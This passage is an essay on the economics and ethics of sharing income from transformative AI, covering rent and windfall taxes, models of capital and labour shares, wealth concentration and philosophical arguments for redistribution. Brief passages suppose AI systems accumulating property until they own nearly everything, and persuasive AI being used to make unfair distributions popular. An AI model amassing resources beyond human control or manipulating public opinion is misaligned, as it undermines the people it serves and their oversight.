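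Governments more often use excess-profit and windfall taxes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes these as aimed at unusually high gains that may come from market power, scarcity or a crisis. Korinek and Lockwood suggest a windfall tax on returns above a set rate as a practical way to tax excess returns on highly autonomous AI. Such a tax is easier to run but does not remove the difficulty, since with a 10% threshold all five successful companies would still owe it.

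### Taxing fixed factors and monopoly profit

To study assets whose supply cannot change, Korinek and Lockwood add a fixed factor $F$, such as unimproved land, to an economy without labour:

$$Y = A K^{\gamma} F^{1-\gamma}$$

Here $K$ is capital that people can produce more of, $A$ is productivity, and $\gamma$ lies between zero and one. In a competitive economy, the owners of the fixed factor receive a share $1-\gamma$ of income. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, for example, they receive 10%.

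A tax on the normal return to capital ($K$) reduces output because people save and build less, but a tax on income from a fixed factor such as land does not, because the amount of land stays the same. Taxing the fixed factor can therefore redistribute a great deal without reducing efficiency if a few people own most of it. The owners still lose, and the price of land falls because buyers expect to keep less of its income.

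Korinek and Lockwood derive how high this tax should be when the government values everyone's welfare equally and cannot raise its consumption tax any further. If $f_i$ is how much of the fixed factor person $i$ owns, and $u'(c_i)$ is the benefit that person would get from one more unit of consumption, the best tax satisfies:

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(u'(c_i),\, f_i\big) = 0$$

Large landowners are usually rich, so an extra unit of income is worth less to them than to other people. The covariance between land ownership and the value of extra income is then negative, so total welfare rises when the government taxes land and divides the revenue equally among everyone. Since the tax does not harm production, the government should keep raising it until the covariance reaches zero.

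This result applies only to things whose supply is fixed. Known rare earth deposits are limited today, but investment might uncover more, and a heavy tax on deposits would discourage the search. Korinek and Lockwood also admit that governments tax rents much less than theory recommends, partly because rents are hard to identify and partly for political reasons. They think the effort would be more worthwhile in an AI economy, because capital's share of income, now only about a third, could grow.

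The same reasoning applies to monopoly profit. A company that chooses the price at which its profit is highest will choose the same price if the government takes half the profit, since half of the largest profit is more than half of any smaller one. The tax therefore doesn't reduce output further, but output stays below the competitive level. In a model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026), an AI monopolist holds back production to keep its price high, and continues to do so under a partial profit tax. A price cap at the competitive level, or a tax on all of the profit, would restore competitive output and leave more to share.

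Jackson and Kanik also find that monopoly profit is at first too small to compensate the workers whom AI displaces. To compensate them, a government would also have to tax the people who build AI, whose wages rise. AI production still needs human workers in this model, so the model describes the approach to TAI rather than TAI itself. They also leave open whether the prospect of monopoly profit speeds up AI development. If it does, investors need some of that profit as a reward, and taxing all of it could slow development.

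### When nobody can separate rent from normal return

If a tax authority can't tell the two kinds of income apart, it may have to tax them at a single rate. Korinek and Lockwood, again assuming that the government cannot raise its consumption tax further, find that the best single rate on capital income is higher than it would be if all of that income were normal return. Each increase falls partly on capital, which discourages saving, and partly on the fixed factor, which raises revenue without discouraging anything. The rate should be higher still if the fixed factor earns a large share of income or if few people own it.

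The data centre example shows the limits of this result. A single tax rate of 50% would raise 6 a year from the data centre that earns 12, but would stop the one that earns 6 from being built. Uncertainty about how much of capital income is rent is therefore a reason to tax it more heavily than a pure normal return but less heavily than land.

### Which claim about redistribution each meaning supports

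The claim that sharing capital income could greatly reduce inequality under TAI uses "capital income" in the broad sense, which includes both normal returns and rent. Growiec and colleagues need this sense because, in their model, capital's share of income approaches one and owners grow rich from normal returns as well as from rent. Premise 5 of the argument, that only institutions that reach capital income can change who is left with little, also relies on the broad sense.

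But under the broad meaning, redistribution could still reduce investment. Growiec and colleagues point out that a tax of nearly 100% on capital income, paid out equally, would make incomes almost equal. Their framework does not include an estimate of how much less people would save and build if they kept almost nothing. In the example, a tax of only 60% was enough to stop the data centre.

The narrow meaning supports a more modest claim, that a government which can identify rent could tax most of it away without reducing investment. The effect on the distribution of income depends on how large the rents are. It could be large if AI companies have lasting market power or land becomes a bottleneck. If every data centre earned exactly 5, a tax on rent would raise nothing, even if the owners of data centres received all the income in the economy.

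Nayebi's meaning of "rent" fits the claim that the more AI income a government can capture, by whatever means, the sooner it can afford a large payment to everyone. This claim doesn't depend on the income being economic rent, so it doesn't show that capturing that income is harmless.

It would be a mistake to combine the claims by defining "capital rents" broadly when estimating how much there is to share and narrowly when estimating how much investment sharing would deter. A government that wants to spread the data centre's 5 as well as its 7 has to accept some loss of investment or get the money another way, such as by taxing consumption or changing who owns the data centre.

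## Who earns the income when AI can do all the work

Premise 2 is that under TAI nearly all income goes to capital, and premise 3 is that few people own most of the capital. Premise 2 describes an economy that doesn't exist yet, so economists have to test it with models. Premise 3 can be partly checked against data on who owns houses and shares today, but it is also a forecast of who will own the robots.

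### Machines and the work of directing them

Growiec and colleagues build their model on the idea that production takes both physical capital, which acts on the world, and cognitive input, which directs it. A truck is useless without a driver, for example, and a driver can't move freight without a truck, but the driver can be a person or an AI system. If $K$ is physical capital, $S$ is cognitive input, $H$ is human cognitive work and $AI$ is the work of AI software, then output $Y$ is:

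$$Y = F(K, S), \qquad S = G(H, AI)$$

They illustrate this with a form that economists often use:

$$Y = \left(\alpha K^{\theta} + (1-\alpha) S^{\theta}\right)^{1/\theta}, \qquad S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta) AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between zero and one. The exponents $\theta$ and $\omega$ determine how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are complements when the exponent is negative, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other, and substitutes when it is positive. At an exponent of one, they are perfectly interchangeable. Growiec and colleagues assume that $\theta$ is always negative, since extra drivers never make up for missing trucks. The sign of $\omega$ depends on how capable AI is.

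If each input's pay follows what it contributes to output, and $\pi_{AI}$ and $\pi_H$ are the shares of income that go to AI software and to workers, the formulas imply:

$$\frac{\pi_{AI}}{\pi_H} = \frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\left(\frac{AI}{H}\right)^{\omega}$$

AI can multiply much faster than people can, so $AI/H$ keeps growing. Whether that helps or hurts workers depends on the sign of $\omega$. Suppose $\beta$ is one half and the amount of AI work grows from equal to human work to 100 times as much. If $\omega$ is −1, AI's income falls from equal to workers' income to a hundredth of it, because the price of AI falls faster than its quantity grows. If $\omega$ is 0.5, AI's income rises to ten times workers' income.

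### From AI as a tool to full automation

While AI is only a tool, $\omega$ is negative and people are the bottleneck. With $\beta$ at one half and $\omega$ at −1, even unlimited AI can't raise cognitive input above twice what people supply. The share of income going to AI software therefore falls towards zero, and workers and the owners of machines divide the rest in stable proportions. Growiec and colleagues write this limit as $AI/S \to 0$, which is true of AI's share of income but not of its quantity, which keeps growing.

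Under partial automation, AI can do some essential tasks alone, and workers move into the ones that still need people. As AI makes everything else cheap, a growing share of spending goes to the work that remains scarce, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. AI's share of income may rise higher and for longer than when AI is only a tool, but it eventually falls to zero too. In the model, this limit is the same whether people are needed for half of the essential tasks or for one in a hundred.

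Under TAI, $\omega$ is positive and no essential task needs a person. As AI outgrows human work, workers' share of income falls towards zero. Owners of machines and of software then divide almost everything:

$$\frac{\pi_K}{\pi_H + \pi_{AI}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{S}{K}\right)^{-\theta}$$

Because $\theta$ is negative, the machines' share of income rises as cognitive input becomes more plentiful relative to machines. Similarly, truck owners would collect nearly all the income from freight if drivers cost nothing. If $\alpha$ is one half and $\theta$ is −1, machines earn half of all income when $S$ equals $K$, 90% when $S$ is nine times $K$, and 99% when $S$ is 99 times $K$. Growiec and colleagues expect cognitive input to become this plentiful because software spreads much faster than anyone can build chips and robots.

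| | Physical capital, including compute and robots | Workers | AI software |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Settles at a stable share | Settle at the remaining share | Falls to zero |
| Partial automation | Same | Same | Falls to zero, perhaps after a longer rise |
| Full automation | Approaches all income | Falls to zero | Falls to zero, perhaps after a sharp rise |

The bottom row depends on cognitive input growing faster than physical capital, but elsewhere in the paper, Growiec and colleagues assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run. If they did, $S/K$ would stay constant, the machines' share would stop somewhere below 100%, and the owners of AI software would receive the rest. Workers' share would still vanish, so premise 2 still holds as long as "capital" includes software. But inequality could be even higher, since fewer people own leading AI models than own capital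 in general.

### A ten-person economy

How this affects individuals depends on how much the economy grows and who owns the capital. Suppose ten people produce an output of 100. Each earns a wage of 6, and one of them also receives 40 from capital. Then AI raises output tenfold, and labour's share falls from 60% to 5%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total wages | 60 | 50 |
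| Income of each of the nine workers | 6 | 5 |
| Income of the owner | 46 | 955 |

The nine workers are slightly poorer in an economy that is ten times as rich. The Gini coefficient for income rises from 0.36 to about 0.86. The highest national figure Trammell and Patel know of is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

The workers lose because labour's share falls by a larger factor than output grows. If labour had kept 6% of the larger output, wages would have stayed at 6, and any higher share would have raised them. If output had instead grown a hundredfold and labour's share had still fallen to 5%, each worker would have earned 50, more than eight times as much as before, with the same inequality as in the table.

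Premise 2 alone doesn't imply that anyone will have a low income. If the ten people owned the capital equally, each would receive 5 in wages and 95 from capital, so labour's small share would hardly matter.

### Who owns the capital now

Growiec and colleagues take all three of the American Gini coefficients they cite (0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares) from Trammell and Patel, so the two works are not independent evidence for these figures.

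The figure for wealth is uncertain. Trammell and Patel's essay originally gave 0.83, from a 2023 report that the bank UBS has since taken offline, and Trammell suspects that figure was wrong. Wealth is much more unequal than income by either figure. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

The figure for shares is Trammell and Patel's own estimate, because they found no direct one. In 2023, American households held publicly traded shares in these proportions:

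| Households, by wealth | Part of all household shareholdings |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

If everyone within each group owned the same amount, the Gini coefficient would be 0.90. The real one is at least that high, apart from rounding, because evening out the holdings within a group can only lower a Gini coefficient. Trammell and Patel don't themselves claim that 0.90 is a strict minimum.

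Growiec and colleagues assume that each kind of asset stays as unequally distributed as it is today. In their model, inequality rises because more income comes from the unequally owned assets. Premise 3 holds under TAI only if today's concentration of ownership lasts, and Trammell and Patel argue that it would get worse.

### Why the gap could keep widening

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In their December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel write that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

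In the past, capital accumulation limited its own effect on inequality. When a haulage company buys more trucks than it has drivers for, the extra trucks earn little, and the drivers can demand higher pay. Saving by the rich therefore lowered the return on capital and raised wages. Most evidence supports this view, including a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, cited by Trammell and Patel, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. If trucks can drive themselves, the company can keep buying them without running short of drivers, and buying more no longer raises drivers' pay.

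If all wealth gained equally from automation, the American Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the current coefficient for wealth. Trammell and Patel expect it to go higher. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Company shares should gain much more than houses, and start-ups designed around AI should gain even more. Trammell and Patel think that with equal tax rates, saving and returns, and no chance events, income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of around 0.95.

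Inequality would keep growing if the rich went on saving more and earning higher returns. For example, if one fortune grows by 10% a year and another by 5%, the ratio of the first to the second grows about tenfold over 50 years and about a hundredfold over a century. Today the gap narrows partly because people without capital can earn wages and entrepreneurs with new ideas overtake old fortunes. Neither would happen if AI did the work and founded the companies. Heirs could still squander their money, but a family that did so could never earn it back, and trusts can already stop heirs from spending an inheritance quickly.

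Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2021), in *Uneven Growth*, find a related effect in an economy where people still work. In their model, households build up wealth but sometimes lose all of it. The long-run return on wealth $r$ is:

$$r = \rho + p\,\sigma\,\alpha_{\text{net}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the return that just compensates people for waiting to consume, $p$ is the rate at which households lose their fortunes, $\sigma$ measures how strongly households want to keep consumption steady over time, and $\alpha_{\text{net}}$ is capital's share of income after depreciation. If $\rho$ is 3%, $p$ is 4% and $\sigma$ is 2, then raising capital's share from 25% to 75% raises the return from 5% to 9%. Automation therefore shifts income towards people who hold fortunes and also makes their existing fortunes grow faster.

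Moll and colleagues fitted an extended version of the model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. The extended model accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in inequality among top incomes. They find that the growing concentration of capital ownership explains much more of this rise than the shift of income towards unequally owned capital. If they are right, Growiec and colleagues, who assume that concentration stays constant, probably understate how much inequality TAI would cause.

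### Whether ordinary savers can buy in

Trammell and Patel attribute much of the difference in returns to private markets. Companies not listed on a stock exchange held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000, compared with 19% now. The value of a modern company often lies in technology that outsiders can't easily judge, and publishing the details could help its competitors. Large investors can pay experts to examine such a company privately, but small savers can't. Trammell and Patel therefore expect many of the best AI investments to stay closed to the public.

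Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, 2026 looks like a counterexample. The company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). The price rose 17% on the first day, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion. By December 4 the shares stood about 45% above the offer price (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, December 2026). A saver who bought at the end of the first day would have gained about 24% in just over two weeks.

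Anthropic's listing shows that a leading AI company can sell shares to the public while it is still growing quickly, so AI returns are not entirely closed to ordinary savers. But the offer covered only about 5% of the company. Anthropic was already worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, and nearly all of that gain had gone to founders, employees and private investors. Savers could have had a small part of it earlier through listed companies that owned stakes in Anthropic. A stock market listing also doesn't reach everyone, since 42% of Americans owned no shares at all in 2022.

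The listing is also weak evidence about a world with TAI. Companies accept the cost and publicity of going public to reach many more investors, and in 2026 the public still has savings worth pursuing. Trammell and Patel note that if a few people owned nearly everything, a company would gain little by selling shares to the rest. They also acknowledge that AI could help small savers, for example by making private companies easier to value or by pooling small sums into large investments.

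### Whether people would remain the owners

Premise 3 assumes that the owners are human. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi lists this among several assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. Another is that governments will respect property rights on an unlimited scale. If AI systems could own property and invested better than people, thezvi argues, they would end up owning all of it.

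Growiec and colleagues consider a case in which AI systems respect human property but accumulate their own. The human part of the economy keeps running but becomes an ever smaller share of the whole. Inequality among humans might rise at first, then fall because the most valuable capital would no longer belong to any of them. A low Gini coefficient among people would therefore be weak evidence that TAI was serving human interests.

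### Whether labour's share would really vanish

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could greatly raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would approach 100%. He thinks labour's share could vanish only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in everything, or if capital grew without limit while workers' total pay fell ever further behind.

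For capital to grow without limit, each new machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value and give savers the return they want, however many machines already exist. Rapid AI progress makes this easier by helping machines replace workers, but it also makes last year's machines obsolete. If chips lose 30% of their value each year and savers want 3%, a new chip has to earn 33% a year. Once returns fall below that, investors stop adding capital. Albrecht thinks capital's share of income could settle at 70% or 80%.

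In the ten-person economy, a capital share of 70% after tenfold growth would leave the workers much better off. Total wages would be 300, so each worker would earn 30, up from 6. The owner would receive 730. Inequality would still be very high, but nobody would have less than before.

A possible reply comes from the model that Growiec and colleagues use, in which labour's share can vanish even if the number of machines stops growing, provided that AI keeps improving. Machines and people don't have to be perfect substitutes either, since any positive $\omega$ is enough. For example, if $\omega$ is 0.5, $\beta$ is one half and AI does 10,000 times as much cognitive work as people, workers receive about 1% of what cognitive work earns. Labour's share doesn't have to reach zero for Premise 2 to hold, because Premise 2 refers to "nearly all" income.

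This reply has a weakness, because AI software has to run on chips. If investors stopped adding chips and engineers couldn't get more work out of each one, AI would stop growing relative to human labour, and labour would keep a stable share, as Albrecht expects. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far useful AI work per chip can rise.

Obsolescence also reduces what owners can spend. If the owner in the ten-person economy has to use 400 of the 950 earned from capital each year to replace outdated machines, 555 is left, including the wage. That is still 111 times a worker's income, but well below the 955 the owner receives before replacing machines.

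### Work that people might keep

Labour's share would also survive if people still had to do some essential tasks. Trammell and Patel agree that if AI were extremely productive but still needed people for some important goods, demand for labour would soar and labour's share of income could even rise. The model gives the same result for partial automation. This doesn't refute premise 2, because AI that still needs people for essential work isn't TAI, but it means AI could transform almost every job without making premise 2 true.

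A harder objection is that customers may still want human workers, such as athletes and nurses, however good the machines are. Trammell and Patel reply that full automation, as they define it, can leave some human jobs in place. It requires only that customers see the machine version as a close enough substitute that they don't shift most of their spending to human work as machine-made goods become plentiful.

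How much such demand could help workers depends on how much of the economy's output people consume. Suppose consumers spend 30% of their money on human-made services and all of it reaches the workers. If the ten people consumed the whole output of 1,000, the workers would earn 300 in total, or 30 each. But if the owner of the capital reinvested four-fifths of output, the workers would earn 30% of the remaining 200, which is 60, or 6 each. That is the same wage they earned before AI arrived.

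Trammell and Patel expect the people who save the most to end up with most of the wealth. Unlike a billionaire who employs many performers and carers, one who puts nearly everything into new robot factories does not spread income widely. If Trammell and Patel are right about who ends up rich, labour's share of income may be very small even if people strongly prefer services provided by humans.

### Wages can rise while labour's share falls

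In January 2026, Trammell and Patel added a note to their essay saying that wages might be very high under full automation. This doesn't contradict their argument, which is about how income is divided, but it matters a great deal for premise 4, on whether most people are left with little.

The production model shows how wages could go either way. It implies that the wage $w$ is:

$$w = (1-\alpha)\,\beta\left(\frac{Y}{S}\right)^{1-\theta}\left(\frac{S}{H}\right)^{1-\omega}$$

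As AI multiplies, $S/H$ grows. Unless AI is a perfect substitute for people, this makes each hour of human work more valuable. But if the stock of machines grows more slowly than cognitive input, $Y/S$ falls, because there are too few machines for people and AI systems to direct. Suppose that $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\omega$ are 0.5, $\theta$ is −1, and human work, AI and capital start out equal. In both cases below, cognitive input grows 100-fold while human work stays the same.

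| | Output | Labour's share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 25% | 1 |
| Machines also grow 100-fold | 100 | 2.5% | 10 |
| Machines grow only tenfold | 18 | 0.5% | 0.33 |

Labour's share of income nearly vanishes in both cases, but wages rise tenfold if machines are built quickly enough to keep pace and fall by two-thirds if they are not. Building machines quickly therefore helps workers in this model, though the machines' owners gain more. The numbers are only illustrative. If AI were a perfect substitute for labour, wages would not rise even when machines kept pace.

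Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, reach a similar conclusion about more ordinary automation. They prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale (where doubling every input doubles output), there is a labour share at which wages are highest. This share depends only on capital per worker. If labour's actual share is higher, further automation lowers it and raises wages. They argue that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to reduce them.

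This is reassuring about moderate automation, but it doesn't settle what happens under TAI. Once labour's share is below the level that maximises wages, a further fall reduces wages. Growiec and colleagues also note that workers whose jobs AI can fully automate will earn only what it costs to have AI do the same work. If a robot costs a dollar an hour to run, a worker it can fully replace will earn about a dollar an hour. That dollar might buy much more than it does now, since robots would also make many goods cheaper, but land and other scarce things might not get cheaper.

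### Whether a capital tax would fall on workers

Albrecht also argues that the main remedy Trammell and Patel propose, a global progressive tax on capital, would hurt workers. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax. If the government takes half of all capital income, a machine has to earn 10% before tax, so investors build only the most productive machines. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, produce less and earn lower wages, while the owners still get their 5%. Albrecht also sees a contradiction, because Trammell and Patel's account of inequality depends on capital that multiplies and moves easily, which is also the hardest kind to tax.

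The argument is strongest when savers supply unlimited capital at one fixed return and none below it. Moll and colleagues regard this as an extreme assumption. In their model, people supply somewhat less capital when returns fall, so owners would accept a lower return after a tax and bear part of its cost.

Wages also matter less to workers as labour's share shrinks. In the ten-person economy after automation, suppose a tax damaged the economy enough to wipe out all wages but still raised 200. If the government split this equally, each of the nine workers would receive 20, four times the 5 they earned before. In a similar reply, thezvi argues that transfers can make up for lost wages and that, if inequality is what matters, redistribution clearly reduces it. Albrecht's warning applies better to the years before TAI, when most people still live on wages and a large fall in investment would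 hurt them more.

### The labour share today

Labour's share of income in the United States is already falling. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8%, the lowest on record (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The series begins in 1947 and measures workers' pay and benefits as a share of the value added by businesses outside farming (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). The share stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), a report on a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr.

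Labour's share is also low on a broader measure. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the income of the whole economy, in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. The two percentages are shares of different totals, so the gap between them doesn't mean that labour's share fell by three points in one quarter.

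AI can't have caused most of this decline. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) dates the fall to the 1980s, decades before businesses had useful chatbots. Barr said that AI has displaced relatively few workers so far, though there are signs that it is replacing younger and less experienced ones in some industries. The economy is also growing far more slowly than the TAI models describe. Output per hour rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

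Ordinary growth is also enough to outweigh the fall in labour's share so far. If the share falls from 62.5% to 52.8%, output per hour has to rise by about 18% for hourly pay to stay the same. At 2.1% growth a year, that takes about eight years, and the actual fall took much longer. The record low is evidence that labour's share can drop a long way in a rich country, which economists once thought unlikely, but not that AI has started to push it towards zero.

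Barr thinks the outcome depends heavily on competition. If AI becomes a cheap commodity, small businesses could use it to grow and the gains might spread widely, but if a few companies dominate, their owners could take most of the gains. Chen and Meng (2026) similarly distinguish between proprietary and commodity AI in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*. In their model, AI narrows skill differences between workers but moves value towards scarce assets that few people own, so overall inequality can rise even as individual performance becomes more equal.

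Cheap AI could help a great deal while businesses still need workers to use it, but it would help less under transformative AI. In the model that Growiec and colleagues use, AI software eventually earns almost nothing, and the income goes to the owners of the chips and robots it runs on.

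## Moral arguments for and against sharing the gains

Premise 4 is that an outcome conflicts with human interests or values if it leaves most people with little. Growiec and colleagues leave that judgement to others, so support for it has to come from moral philosophy. In the ten-person economy after automation, output is 1,000, of which the owner has 955 and the nine workers have 5 each. Many people would call this unfair, but they could favour quite different remedies.

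### A floor, a limit and equal shares

A guaranteed floor is an income below which nobody falls. A limit on inequality restricts the gap between the richest and the poorest, and equal shares give everyone the same. If redistribution did not reduce output, the ten-person economy could look like this:

| Aim | Each worker | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 5 | 955 |
| A floor of 20 | 20 | 820 |
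| A limit of five to one | 71 | 357 |
| Equal shares | 100 | 100 |

An argument for one of these aims does not necessarily support the others, because a society can meet one aim while failing another. If output rose to 10,000 and the floor stayed at 20, nobody would fall below the floor, but the owner would have almost 500 times as much as a worker. A government could enforce the five-to-one limit by destroying most of the owner's income, which would leave the owner with 25 and each worker still with 5.

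### What one more unit is worth

Economists usually assume diminishing marginal utility, which means that each extra unit of income adds less to a person's well-being than the one before. This gives a simple argument for sharing:

1. An extra unit of income does more good for a poor person than for a rich one.
2. An outcome is better if it contains more well-being in total.
3. Therefore, moving income from rich to poor improves the outcome, provided that little income is lost on the way.

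If utility is the natural logarithm of income, an extra unit is worth one divided by the income a person already has. The value of a unit to a worker, compared with its value to the owner, is:

$$\frac{u'(5)}{u'(955)} = \frac{1/5}{1/955} = 191$$

Total well-being keeps rising until all ten people have 100, so the argument seems to favour equal shares, though most of the gain comes early. A floor of 20 costs the owner 135 and achieves half the gain that equal shares would bring. A floor of 50 costs 405 and achieves about 82%. If higher taxes shrink the economy, someone who accepts this argument may have good reason to stop well before equality.

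One objection is that nobody can measure one person's well-being against another's, and the logarithm is only an assumption. That assumption strongly favors sharing, since under it equal shares would beat the original distribution even if sharing cut output from 1,000 to 85. It may also not hold in future. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, suggests that extra resources might lose their value more slowly if they could buy more time, and not only entertainments that nobody has time for. If the owner's last unit bought as much healthy life as a worker's next one, the ratio would fall from 191 to 1 and the argument for sharing would fail.

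Only a strange technology would produce that result, however. If money could buy extra years, the workers would want them too, and people with 5 units each could afford very few. Exactly how much more good a unit does for someone who lacks basic things depends on the formula, but the claim that it does more good needs only a rough comparison between people, like those doctors and parents make all the time.

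### Choosing without knowing your place

John Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own wealth, talents or social position. Roughly, the argument is:

1. Fair principles are the ones people would choose if they could not favour themselves.
2. People who might turn out to be anyone would protect themselves against the worst position.
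3. Therefore, fair principles make the worst position as good as possible.

The result is Rawls's difference principle. *Original Position*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the principle permits inequalities only if they make the least advantaged better off than any alternative economic system would. If letting the owner keep 200 encouraged enough investment to give each worker 110, Rawls would prefer that to 100 for everyone. Equal basic liberties and fair opportunities take priority over the difference principle.

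*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) argues against judging a system only by its worst position. Suppose one system gives ten people 100 each, and another gives nine of them 99 each and the tenth 5,000. The maximin principle favours the first system, which seems far too cautious. People who thought they were equally likely to be any of the ten would probably choose the second.

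This disagreement makes no difference in the original ten-person economy. Someone choosing behind the veil would face a 90% chance of getting 5, and with logarithmic utility the gamble would be worth only as much as a guaranteed income of about 8.5. Both approaches reject the gamble. Korinek and Stiglitz's insurance argument works similarly.

The disagreement does matter once a society guarantees an adequate minimum income. According to *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls came to accept that caution alone can't justify the difference principle over a system with equal liberties and such a minimum, because even the worst position in that system is tolerable. He therefore relied on reciprocity, the idea that the better off should not gain at the expense of the worse off. He also feared that a guaranteed minimum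 without limits on inequality would produce a discouraged underclass that lived on welfare and took no part in politics.

Rawls thought a just constitution should guarantee a floor, the minimum that people need to use their basic liberties, but he left the difference principle to ordinary legislation. He objected that people would argue endlessly over the size of a bare minimum. One formula he discussed sets it at a third of the median market income. In the ten-person economy, automation would lower this floor from 2 to about 1.7, because the median income falls from 6 to 5 even though output rises tenfold.

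Transformative AI also creates a problem for Rawls's theory. By his definition, the least advantaged do their fair share of work, and he saw the difference principle as a fair way to divide what people produce together. If machines do all the work, it is less clear why their owner should owe other people anything in return. A defender of Rawls could reply that the owner doesn't work either, and so can't claim a larger share as a reward for effort. Rawls also held that people who refuse to work must support themselves, but only where work is plentiful.

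### Who built the technology

Some arguments for sharing are based on past contributions instead of need. AI systems depend on publicly funded science and on text, pictures and code made by people. If contributors to a product deserve part of what it earns, the public deserves part of what AI earns. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, include rewarding these contributions among the goals of spreading AI profits, and describe training data as the product of centuries of human effort. Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026), in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, describe the public as a "co-owner of AI" and favour a tax to secure that status.

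*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that people who generate data receive almost nothing for it, partly because one person's data is worth little to a company that already has everyone else's. A critic could conclude that each contributor deserves almost nothing.

Measuring each contribution by what would be lost without it doesn't justify letting an AI company keep most of the gains. Suppose ten people's writing makes a model worth 100. Removing one person's writing would lower its value to 99, but removing all ten people's would leave it worth nothing. If the company pays each writer the 1 that their own work adds, it pays out 10 and keeps 90. But if a rival company could have built the same model, the company's own contribution is also small by this measure.

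Identifying the contributors is harder. Many are dead, some wrote a great deal and others nothing, and scientists often publish so that anybody can use their results for free. It may be better to treat this knowledge as an inheritance to which everyone living has an equal claim. The argument would then support equal shares of the income from that inheritance, but not of all income. If the inheritance produced 10% of output, or 100, each person would receive 10. The workers would have 15 each and the owner 865. The argument doesn't limit this gap, and it supports an adequate minimum income only if the inherited part is large enough.

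### Who bears the danger

Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", which *Superintelligence 28* quotes. Under this principle, people should develop superintelligence only if it is meant to benefit everyone and to serve moral ideals that most people hold. One reason to accept it is that everyone bears the danger of building very powerful AI:

1. Building transformative AI exposes everyone to some risk of catastrophe, including people who never agreed to it.
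2. People who impose a serious risk on others without their consent owe them compensation.
3. Therefore, those who build it owe something to everyone.

The debt could be large. If a life is worth $5 million, a 1% risk of death is worth $50,000 for each person exposed to it.

Most people who walk also drive, or rely on others who do, so the risks and benefits of driving roughly balance, and nobody expects drivers to compensate every pedestrian they put at risk. By contrast, a small number of companies choose to build leading AI systems, and the people at risk include many who may never own shares in those companies. These people might benefit from AI in other ways, such as better medicine, which would reduce what the companies owe them. But for those who also lose their wages, cheaper medicine may not make up for the loss.

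A more troubling objection is that compensating people for a risk might seem to make it acceptable to impose. If the danger is great, perhaps nobody should build the technology, and the money would be useless to the dead in any case. Someone can accept this and still support sharing the gains. Compensation doesn't make the risk acceptable to impose, but imposing it and also keeping all the gains is even less fair to the people exposed.

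Since each person has one life at stake, the argument supports a roughly equal payment to everyone, regardless of need or nationality. It doesn't support equal incomes, and it would justify only a tiny payment if the risk turned out to be tiny.

*Superintelligence 28* also gives a practical reason to agree early on sharing the gains: people find it easier to cooperate before they know who will benefit most. This uncertainty is a weak, real-world version of Rawls's veil of ignorance, and it weakens further as the likely winners become easier to identify.

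### Taxes that make the system legitimate

In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, the economist Weinzierl (2025) comments on their work on public finance after AI. Standard tax theory usually advises against taxing capital, but most countries tax dividends, interest, capital gains and company profits. Weinzierl thinks the theory overlooks that taxation also serves "to legitimate the political-economic system", a benefit that may far exceed the cost of discouraging some investment. He expects the case for taxing capital to be stronger once the owners of transformative AI are extremely rich.

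Weinzierl doesn't set out the moral reasoning in detail, but a possible version is that ownership depends on laws that bind everybody, including people who own nothing. A society can fairly ask people to obey those laws only if they have good reason to accept them, and people left with 5 in an economy of 1,000 may have no such reason. Taxes that give them part of the gains would give them one. In the GovAI seminar transcript *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expressed a related doubt that a capitalist society could succeed for long if most people owned none of the gains.

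Most countries tax capital, but that is weak evidence for this argument, because governments may simply need the money or find companies easy to tax. A more serious problem is that people's acceptance of a distribution doesn't make it fair. People can get used to a bad deal, and owners with very persuasive AI systems might be able to make almost any distribution popular.

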